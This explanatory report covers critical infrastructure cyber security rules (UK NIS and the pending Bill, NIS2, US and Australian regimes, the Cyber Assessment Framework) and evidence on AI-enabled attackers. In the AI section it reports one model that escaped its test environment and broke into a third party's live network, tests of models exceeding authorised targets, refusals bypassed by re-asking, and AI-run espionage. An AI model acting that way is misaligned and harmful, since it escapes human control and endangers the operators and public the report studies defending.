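# Changing critical infrastructure security rules for attackers who use AI

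## How governments regulate the cyber security of essential services

Cyber security rules for critical infrastructure are laws requiring the organisations that run electricity, drinking water, hospitals and transport to protect their computers. Most are recent; the European Union adopted its first in 2016, and Britain's took effect in 2018. Legislators wrote them when a serious attack usually took skilled people months of work. Some attackers now use AI for part of that work, so an organisation could follow every rule and still be an easy target.

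### Services, operators and two kinds of computer

An essential service is one whose loss would seriously harm the public. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes essential services as those that citizens use daily and whose interruption would disrupt society. The operator is the organisation legally responsible for running the service, such as a water company or a hospital trust.

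Operators seldom run everything themselves. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that provided pathology services to the NHS. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, an official guide to the cyber security law now before Parliament. The attackers had no need to break into a hospital. Fewer than one in ten British operators felt confident about managing the risks from their wider supply chain, a figure that DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) takes from an official review of the existing rules. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the new law.)

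An operator's information technology handles office work such as email, billing, patient records and staff rotas, while its operational technology controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and switchgear. A failed update to an email server disrupts office work, but a failed update to a pump controller can cut off the water. Engineers therefore update operational technology rarely, often only during a planned shutdown, and keep it in service for decades. Much of it becomes legacy technology, meaning equipment still in use that its maker no longer updates. Offices have this problem too, and POST reports that "risky legacy" systems made up 28% of the British public sector's IT in 2024.

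Office and plant systems are rarely as separate as engineers would like, because managers want live data from the plant and technicians want to log in from home. An attack on the office can stop the plant even if it never reaches the plant's systems. When criminals encrypted office systems at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, in May 2021, the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution.

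### How an intrusion unfolds

Security specialists describe an intrusion, such as one meant to disrupt a water company, as a series of stages. The best-known model, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, has seven stages, but they can be combined into four without losing much.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which login pages the company has left open to the internet, what software runs behind them and who the company's engineers are. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in a device that faces the internet. The first machine the attacker reaches is rarely the target, so they move through the network, collecting more passwords, gaining administrators' rights and looking for a path from the office systems to the pump controls. Finally, the attacker might steal data, lock files for ransom or shut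 down the treatment works.

Attackers can wait a long time between the last two stages. The DSIT statement cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted critical sectors in the United States. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. A rule that counts only disruptions would miss a serious intrusion like this for as long as the attacker left the operator's services running.

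A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner never intended. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for taking advantage of that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare.

Most attacks do not need a zero-day. Once the maker publishes a fix, or patch, anyone can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw, then attack operators that have not installed the patch. The exposure window is the time from when a working exploit exists until the operator closes the flaw. It gets shorter if the operator patches faster and longer if an attacker produces the exploit sooner. Producing exploits is the part of an attacker's work where AI matters most for regulation.

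### Four questions for the rule-maker

A security regime for operators has to specify which attacker the operator must withstand, what the operator must achieve, how it proves that it has done so, and what it must report when something goes wrong.

Legislators mostly don't specify which attackers the operators of essential services must defend against. The British regulations require an operator to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to its systems, which include power cuts, human error and equipment failure as well as hackers. Nobody can judge what is proportionate without some idea of who might attack, so British regulators set a profile, the set of results they expect from a given kind of operator. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) explains that a basic profile is meant for common attacks and an enhanced one for more sophisticated threats.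 The American nuclear regulator is unusual in defining by regulation the threat, including cyber attack, that a power station must defend against.

Rules on what an operator must achieve are broadly either prescriptive, naming the action to take, or outcome-based, naming the result. Under the mandatory standards for the North American power grid, which are prescriptive, an owner of the more important grid systems must check at least once every 35 days for newly released security patches that apply to its equipment. It then has 35 more days to install each one or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes and nearly all British cyber regulators use, is outcome-based. Under it, the operator is expected to manage known vulnerabilities so that they do not harm the essential service,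 but there is no set number of days for doing so.

An inspector can check compliance with the 35-day rule from a log, and two inspectors will reach the same conclusion. But if attackers learn to turn a patch into an exploit overnight, operators can still lawfully take 35 days until somebody rewrites the standard. The outcome rule doesn't need rewriting, because a month's delay that was good enough in 2020 may not be good enough now. This helps only if the operator and the assessor notice that attackers have changed and agree on what the operator must now do.

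Governments must decide how operators prove that they comply with the rules. An operator may assess itself, submit to an inspector or outside auditor, or let authorised testers attack its live systems. These methods differ considerably in cost and in how much they reveal. For example, a tester who guesses a password has found a weakness that an auditor could miss by only reading the password policy. Governments must also choose whether operators report only attacks that disrupted the service or also those that could have.

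### Four regimes

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 implemented the EU's first NIS directive in British law. They cover operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Twelve regulators enforce them, on the reasoning that a gas network and a hospital face different risks. For example, Ofgem and the energy department jointly oversee electricity, the Drinking Water Inspectorate shares responsibility for water, and the Information Commissioner oversees the digital services. An official review in 2020 found that the regulations were raising standards, though unevenly across sectors. POST counts 13 sectors that the government treats as critical national infrastructure, while the regulations cover five, and separate laws apply to telecoms and finance.

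The EU has since replaced its first directive with a second, NIS2, which member states were supposed to write into national law by October 2024. NIS2 covers much more than the first directive, including food, postal services, waste and parts of manufacturing, and applies to roughly 160,000 organisations, according to Shelby. Each must have measures in a list of areas that includes incident handling, supply chain security and the treatment of vulnerabilities, so NIS2 is somewhere between a pure outcome rule and a checklist. Managers are directly responsible for compliance and must take training, and the maximum fine for the most important entities is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Banks and other financial firms have a separate and more detailed EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires the significant ones to undergo tests that imitate real attackers.

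The United States has no general law on the cyber security of essential services. Federal agencies regulate each sector separately, using the powers Congress has given them. The electricity grid has detailed standards. Pipelines had no mandatory federal cyber rules until the Colonial Pipeline attack, after which the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency directives. Pipeline companies complained that the required steps did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 the agency rewrote the directives to specify results instead of steps. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water industry bodies sued. A water utility and a grid company can therefore have very different duties even when they face the same attacker. Congress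 has passed one law that applies across sectors, a 2022 act on incident reporting.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act dates from 2018 and covers eleven sectors. Amendments in 2021 and 2022 made it much stronger. Operators of many kinds of asset must keep a written risk management programme, meet one of several named cyber security frameworks or an equivalent, and send the government an annual report approved by their board. The government can also require exercises, vulnerability assessments and other measures for a small number of assets of the highest national importance. Ministers may authorise officials to step in during a serious attack if the operator cannot or will not deal with it. Letting operators choose among named frameworks is a compromise that sets a minimum standard without dictating each control.

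### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain is now rewriting its regime, partly because ministers can no longer amend the 2018 regulations without a new act of Parliament. They made the regulations under the European Communities Act 1972 and lost the power to update them when Parliament repealed that act on leaving the EU. Meanwhile, the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. That count includes attacks on retailers, manufacturers and others outside the regulations, so it is better evidence of a worsening threat than of failure by regulated operators.

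The Bill extends the regime to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electrical load through smart appliances and car chargers. DSIT estimated in 2025 that 900 to 1,100 IT management companies would be covered. Regulators will be able to designate individual suppliers as critical, a fairly direct response to the pathology attack. Operators will have to report more types of incident, and sooner. The maximum fine will be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers will be able to set priorities for the twelve regulators, issue a code of practice, direct operators to act against an imminent threat to national security, and amend the regime through secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing act).

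The government estimates that the Bill will cost under £150 million a year, and compares this with an estimate that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the Bill's likely benefit, since most of those businesses will remain outside it. Directors will not be personally liable under the Bill, partly because ministers want to keep the law proportionate, according to *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May.

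The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 12 November 2025. MPs debated its principles on 6 January 2026 and passed it on 16 June, and it reached the Lords the next day, according to the Bill's page on the UK Parliament website. In August the government floated further measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026). On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

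Peers wanted the Bill to do more and defeated the government twice in October, once over regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose and once over a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). In November a Lords committee on national resilience called the Bill's scope limited but accepted that the baseline would be useful. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and rejected one, number 108, by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

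Passing the Bill will change little for operators at first. The power to amend the regime takes effect on the day of Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. The ministers' statement of priorities and the new rules on sharing information take effect two months later. Nearly everything else requires secondary legislation, which will follow consultation. This includes the wider reporting duty, the powers of direction, and the duties on data centres, IT management companies and critical suppliers. Slaughter and May expected Royal Assent in early 2027, implementation later that year and compliance deadlines probably in 2028. Quick agreement between the two Houses might bring Royal Assent forward without much effect on the compliance deadlines. Until the new duties start, the 2018 regulations will continue to apply to existing operators but not to the IT management companies with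 access to their networks.

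## What attackers can now do with AI

An AI-capable attacker is a person or group whose speed, scale or skill in an attack depends materially on AI. A criminal qualifies if they could not have tampered with a pump controller without a program that a model wrote, even if they barely understand the program. A skilled state group qualifies if AI lets the same team handle thirty victims at a time instead of one. A criminal who only asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a deceptive email does not qualify, because they would have sent the email anyway.

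People also use "AI attack" for cases where an AI agent (a model that acts by itself, for example by running programs) exceeds its instructions without anyone intending an attack. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports that in July 2026 a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into a third party's live network. The report calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models, and cites it as a sign that the model has become the attacker. But no person had picked the victim or wanted anything from it. OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An operator may need the same defences against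 a stray agent as against a criminal, but a regulator cannot describe the agent's aims or expect the threat of arrest to deter it.

Attackers can also target an operator's own AI system, and they may not need AI to do so. NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, warns that companies increasingly connect such systems to their data and even to operational technology, which gives attackers another way in. The operator's protection depends mostly on how it sets up its AI and what it lets the AI control.

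### Speed, scale, cost and skill

AI can help an attacker in several ways, and an attacker may get one kind of help without the others.

Speed is how quickly an attacker completes each stage of an intrusion. Faster attackers lengthen the exposure window. The NCSC judged in 2025 that attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw.

Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle at once. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told American legislators that small operators with thin defences may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that this will probably change as attackers automate more of the work. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association funded by leading AI developers. A small water company that has relied on being an unattractive target should probably worry more about scale than about any other advantage AI gives attackers.

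AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs. Someone who wanted to interfere with an industrial controller used to have to get one or study its manuals, a security specialist told Sabin (2026) in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Much of that knowledge now comes with the model. Similarly, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code will write and run scripts that an attacker once had to know how to produce, and that the remaining difficulty, installing the agent, is shrinking because chatbots can help with it. It also reports that one model exploited the progress a different model had already made in a target system. An operator that cleans up only partly after an intrusion may therefore leave the next attacker with most of the work already done.

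The less each attempt costs, the more often an attacker can try. If a model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts, as the best model did on an industrial test described below, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. For ten attempts, that is about 97%. A tool that usually fails can therefore still be useful to an attacker if each attempt costs little. This assumes that nobody notices the failures, since an operator who detects an early attempt may be able to prevent later ones.

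### Tests on simulated office networks

The most detailed public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before and after release. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's office network. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and reaching the goal takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The designers planted the weaknesses along the route, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

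No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished it, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anyone who tracks the threat by watching for new product names can miss this kind of improvement between versions.

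Attempts are cheap. AISI allowed each one up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for. At list prices, a run of that size cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. None of these four models finished the range, though, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older, weaker Anthropic model. AISI also compared the costs of pairs of models on shorter exercises that both solved every time. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, which is a fairer measure of how far prices have fallen for work both can do.

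An attacker can also get further by giving the same model more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind The Last Ones, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, and the paper reports no point at which the gains stopped.

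AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and the designers planted no route through it, so a model had to find one.

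AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Twelve attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 about one time in twenty, but even that rate would give an operator little reassurance.

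GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Most headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. AISI's researchers paid more attention to how the models worked. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the researchers had not seen a model do on their ranges before.

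Several features of the test limit what a regulator can conclude from it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of them. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave a model less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI blocked internet access throughout. A mistake in AISI's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

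In The Last Ones the model starts inside the network by design, and in Zero Energy a set-up mistake effectively started it inside. The results are therefore strong evidence about the middle of an intrusion, when the attacker moves through a network and takes control of it, but much weaker evidence about getting in. AISI plans to start some attempts outside the network in the next version, so that getting in is tested separately.

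Other tests measure more directly how well AI can find a way into a system. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, outside testers had OpenAI's models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges respectively. Both models did at least as well on hard challenges as on medium ones, so Irregular's ratings probably don't closely match how difficult the challenges are for a model. In a separate AISI experiment, a frontier model found a five-step path through a cloud computing set-up that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Using the model cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed the path.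 Defenders can also use a model to search for such paths.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI measures the pace of change with shorter exercises that each test a particular skill. Its staff estimate how long each exercise would take a human expert, and they have timed real experts on over a third of the exercises. A model's time horizon is how long an expert would need for exercises at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

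In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Recent growth has therefore probably been faster than the 4.7-month estimate implies.

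Leaving out any single earlier model moves the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI on general software work, imply a similar 4.2 months. But the estimate is fragile because AISI is running out of exercises hard enough to test the models. Its longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

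Meserole disagrees that anything sudden has happened. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the top score on a well-known software engineering benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. The best models at that point scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%, only slightly above the forecast. Meserole adds that AI systems have found unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024. His organization's members include Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some interest in presenting their products as expected, but his numbers are correct. However, a benchmark capped at 100% is poorly suited to showing a jump, and AISI's exercises test hacking rather than software engineering. The dispute matters less for regulators, because rules that legislators revise every few years would fall behind even on the slower of AISI's two estimates.

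### Who can get hold of these models

The public cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra in the form AISI tested. OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards on hacking requests and reserved a more permissive version for security professionals it has vetted. A criminal who wants its full ability must get around those safeguards. In 2025, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to concentrate on bypassing such safeguards and then sell the resulting tools as a service to less skilled ones.

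Criminals can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. No company can monitor how people use these models or withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's exercises, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of a newer Chinese model, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Even so, an attacker can download for free, and use without supervision,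 a model that hacks roughly as well as the best models of five months earlier.

### Industrial systems

Operators have to protect plant equipment as well as office networks. AISI has one range that imitates this equipment, Cooling Tower, where the model must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. As with The Last Ones, the network was small and undefended.

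A much larger study, by the cyber security company Frenos, tested 10 models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave each model information about potential targets and asked it to work out the steps to a particular objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete attack plan, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

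Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered to be at the frontier, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. This spread is more useful than an average over all ten models, because an attacker will use whichever available model works best. It is strange that an open-weight model beat three frontier ones, but refusals might partly explain it, because a model that declines to help also fails to produce a plan.

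There are good reasons to treat the 90% figure with care. Frenos sells security services and gains if operators are frightened. It did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether the public can use the three strongest models. Most importantly, writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The models already had information about their targets, which a real attacker would have to collect, and no plan was tested against equipment that behaved unexpectedly or staff who noticed something wrong. On the other hand, the researchers used a fairly simple set-up to guide the models, and Frenos's chief technology officer thought a better one would have raised the scores.

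Failed attacks also carry more risk in a plant than in an office. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so an unskilled attacker with a mediocre plan could disrupt service or do real damage without achieving their goal.

### Attacks on real organisations

There is less evidence from real attacks than from tests, and the best-documented case is a spying campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information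 as stolen secrets. Booz Allen describes the campaign as the first large-scale espionage operation that AI conducted almost entirely. The account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind it.

Less complete reports support the same conclusion. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Meserole told legislators that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents across the stages of an attack, and that fairly unsophisticated criminals were making money from ransomware written by AI.

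For utilities, the clearest case comes from American water systems. US officials warned in August 2026 that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. The device had played a key role in a continuing series of attacks on water systems. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, but disruption was otherwise limited. AI supplied the skill to write a working tool for a specialised device. As Sabin reports it, the officials' warning contains no indication that AI chose the targets or ran the attacks.

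Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites. The shutdown had no effect on the wider power supply. One industrial security specialist had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks, but Sabin gives no evidence that the hackers used AI in the British one. Investigators have not said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

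Two other attacks show how much harm is possible without AI. In December 2025 attackers struck Poland's energy grid, and Britain and EU member states have blamed Russia's FSB security service. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter if the attack had succeeded, and it attributes no part of the attack to AI. In October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigeration units and the food thawed. Fridges across Europe had the same weakness, and NCSC staff worked through the night to contact British organisations that had the equipment. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said this was not an AI attack. The refrigeration systems ran on legacy technology, and their owners had connected them directly to the internet with default passwords.

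Almost anyone is a threat to an operator in that position. AI lets more people find such equipment and work out what to do with it, and it makes searching for thousands of examples worthwhile.

Confirmed cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company, and investigators cannot always tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code.

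### What officials expect by 2028

By 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Horne made this forecast in a lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank, and also said that the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that states were behind about three quarters of them.

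British government analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" to mean 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" to mean 25% to 35%. If Horne used the word in that sense, the NCSC sees at least a one in four chance that the forecast won't come true by then. Legacy technology is the obvious place for it to come true first, because attackers can keep using its known flaws for as long as it stays in service.

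The NCSC's annual report in November 2026 said AI is highly likely to increase the scale and efficiency of hostile operations. Headlines tended to omit its further judgement that attackers are more likely to use AI to enhance existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. If this is right, it's fairly good news for regulators, because a rule can require operators to fix known vulnerabilities or isolate equipment they can't repair, but it can't require them to patch a flaw that nobody has reported to the maker.

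In May 2025, the NCSC had similarly expected AI to improve attackers' existing techniques more than to create new kinds of attack. It thought AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems. It made an exception for skilled groups able to adapt or build their own models, which it thought highly likely to get better at finding and exploiting zero-days.

More recent evidence casts some doubt on the division between exploiting known flaws and finding new ones. Days before the NCSC published its report, governments and companies rushed out updates after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Irregular's tests involved unknown flaws in real products, and the Astra models found a route through Zero Energy that no one had planted. The NCSC may still be right about what most attackers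 will do, because known flaws are plentiful and easier to exploit.

In the 2025 assessment, the analysts also thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack against a well-defended organisation. But the Astra models were able to work without human help through a network that security professionals had designed to resist them, which weakens the reasoning behind the forecast. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They expected AI to make attacks faster, more complex and easier to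 mount (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks, though probably in ways that an alert defender could detect. It said any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. That is before most of the Bill's new duties are likely to apply.

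The NCSC was most concerned about networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, or of the CAF. The NCSC wrote the CAF, so its confidence in the framework is unsurprising. Zero Energy fell despite following many recommended practices, but nobody was monitoring it for intruders, which the CAF also expects operators to do.

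## How the Cyber Assessment Framework judges an operator

The NCSC published the first Cyber Assessment Framework in April 2018, a few weeks before Britain's NIS Regulations took effect. An assessment under the current version, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* (August 2025), produces 41 grades. The framework has no overall score or formula for combining them, so somebody has to decide which grades matter most for a given operator.

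### Objectives, outcomes and indicators

The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against cyber attack, detecting security events, and minimising the impact of incidents. The NCSC divides these into 14 principles, and each principle into contributing outcomes, which are the results that an assessor grades. The system security principle, for example, has four outcomes: secure design, secure configuration, secure management and vulnerability management.

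Protection accounts for 20 of the 41 outcomes, risk management for nine, detection for seven, and response and recovery for five. These numbers are a poor guide to importance. An operator that counted its good grades would give protection four times the weight of response and recovery, which makes little sense for a company that supplies drinking water.

Each outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, short statements that describe a typical operator at each grade. To be graded "achieved", an operator should normally match every statement in that column. Matching a single statement in the "not achieved" column is normally enough to fail the operator on that outcome. Thirty-two outcomes also have a middle grade, "partially achieved", for operators that fall short but still get a real security benefit. The NCSC warns that this grade should mean "more than giving credit for doing something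 vaguely relevant". The other nine outcomes are pass or fail, including board direction and asset management (knowing what equipment, software and data the operator depends on).

Assessors have more discretion than these rules suggest. An indicator might not apply to an operator, and the assessor can still award "achieved" if another measure does the same job. The NCSC describes grading as mainly a matter of expert judgement and warns against using the indicators as a checklist. This makes it harder for an operator to pass by taking pointless measures, but it also means that two competent assessors can grade the same operator differently.

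### Grading vulnerability management

The indicators for vulnerability management cover several kinds of flaw and how the operator checks for them.

| | Not achieved | Partially achieved | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that outsiders can reach | The operator doesn't deal with them promptly | The operator deals with them promptly | The operator deals with them promptly |
| Flaws in internal systems | The operator doesn't know which published flaws affect it | The operator tracks them all, but some have only temporary protection for an extended period | The operator tracks them all and deals with them promptly |
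| Legacy technology | It has no suitable protection, or the operator isn't trying to replace it | It has temporary protection while the operator moves to supported products | The operator uses supported products as far as it can |
| Testing | The operator hasn't tested recently | The operator tests regularly | The operator tests regularly and has outsiders verify the results |

The framework doesn't list the documents an operator must produce, but an assessor would probably want an inventory of software and equipment matched against published flaws, records of when each fix came out and when staff installed it, a dated plan for replacing legacy technology, and the latest test report. Suppose the records show that staff fixed a login page four days after its patch came out, but that a pump controller has gone eight months without its patch while a firewall rule blocks the vulnerable function.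 This is compatible with "partially achieved". To get "achieved", the operator would have to persuade the assessor that the firewall rule was an adequate permanent solution.

Some operators don't fit any column. An operator that tracks flaws in most but not all of its software falls short of "partially achieved", but may not match any of the "not achieved" statements either. The assessor has to choose a column and decide what counts as "promptly".

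### Who does the assessing

Operators can assess themselves, or a regulator can assess them, either directly or through a qualified outside organisation such as a company the NCSC has vetted. The NCSC has no regulatory role, so it can't require an operator to use the framework or penalise one for a bad result.

GovAssure assesses critical government systems against the CAF through self-assessment and review. According to the UK government's *GovAssure newsletters*, organisations settled the scope of their assessments in September and October 2025 and graded themselves between November and January. An independent or peer review followed in February and March, then an improvement plan in April and May. The UK government's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026) contains a 55-page example report, in which the reviewer goes through the contributing outcomes under each objective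 and ends with a table of risks and recommendations. From 2026/27 the government is restricting who may carry out these reviews, a change linked to an NCSC scheme that vets cyber audit companies.

Self-assessment is cheap, and an operator's own engineers know its systems better than a visitor does, but they might also want a good result. The framework includes an outcome on assurance, meaning the grounds an operator has for believing that its defences work. An operator fails this outcome if it assumes it is secure because nothing has gone wrong so far. To pass, it must be able to justify its confidence to a third party, who can verify it. An unchecked self-assessment is therefore hard to reconcile with the framework's own standard for evidence.

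### From grades to a demand

An operator that achieved all 41 outcomes would be some way beyond basic cyber hygiene, and the NCSC doesn't suggest that every operator needs to go that far. A regulator's profile might set "achieved" as the target for some outcomes and "partially achieved" for others, and treat the rest as not applicable.

The UK government has two profiles for its own systems. To build the lower one, the baseline profile, officials modelled the most likely damaging attacks on government and worked out which indicators would prevent each attack, or detect it and limit the harm, according to the government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon*. The government calls this profile an "aspirational minimum standard". The enhanced profile is for organisations that face a higher threat, for example because they hold large sets of personal data or perform national security functions. Even for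 the enhanced profile, the government does not assume that a system can or should keep out an advanced state attacker entirely.

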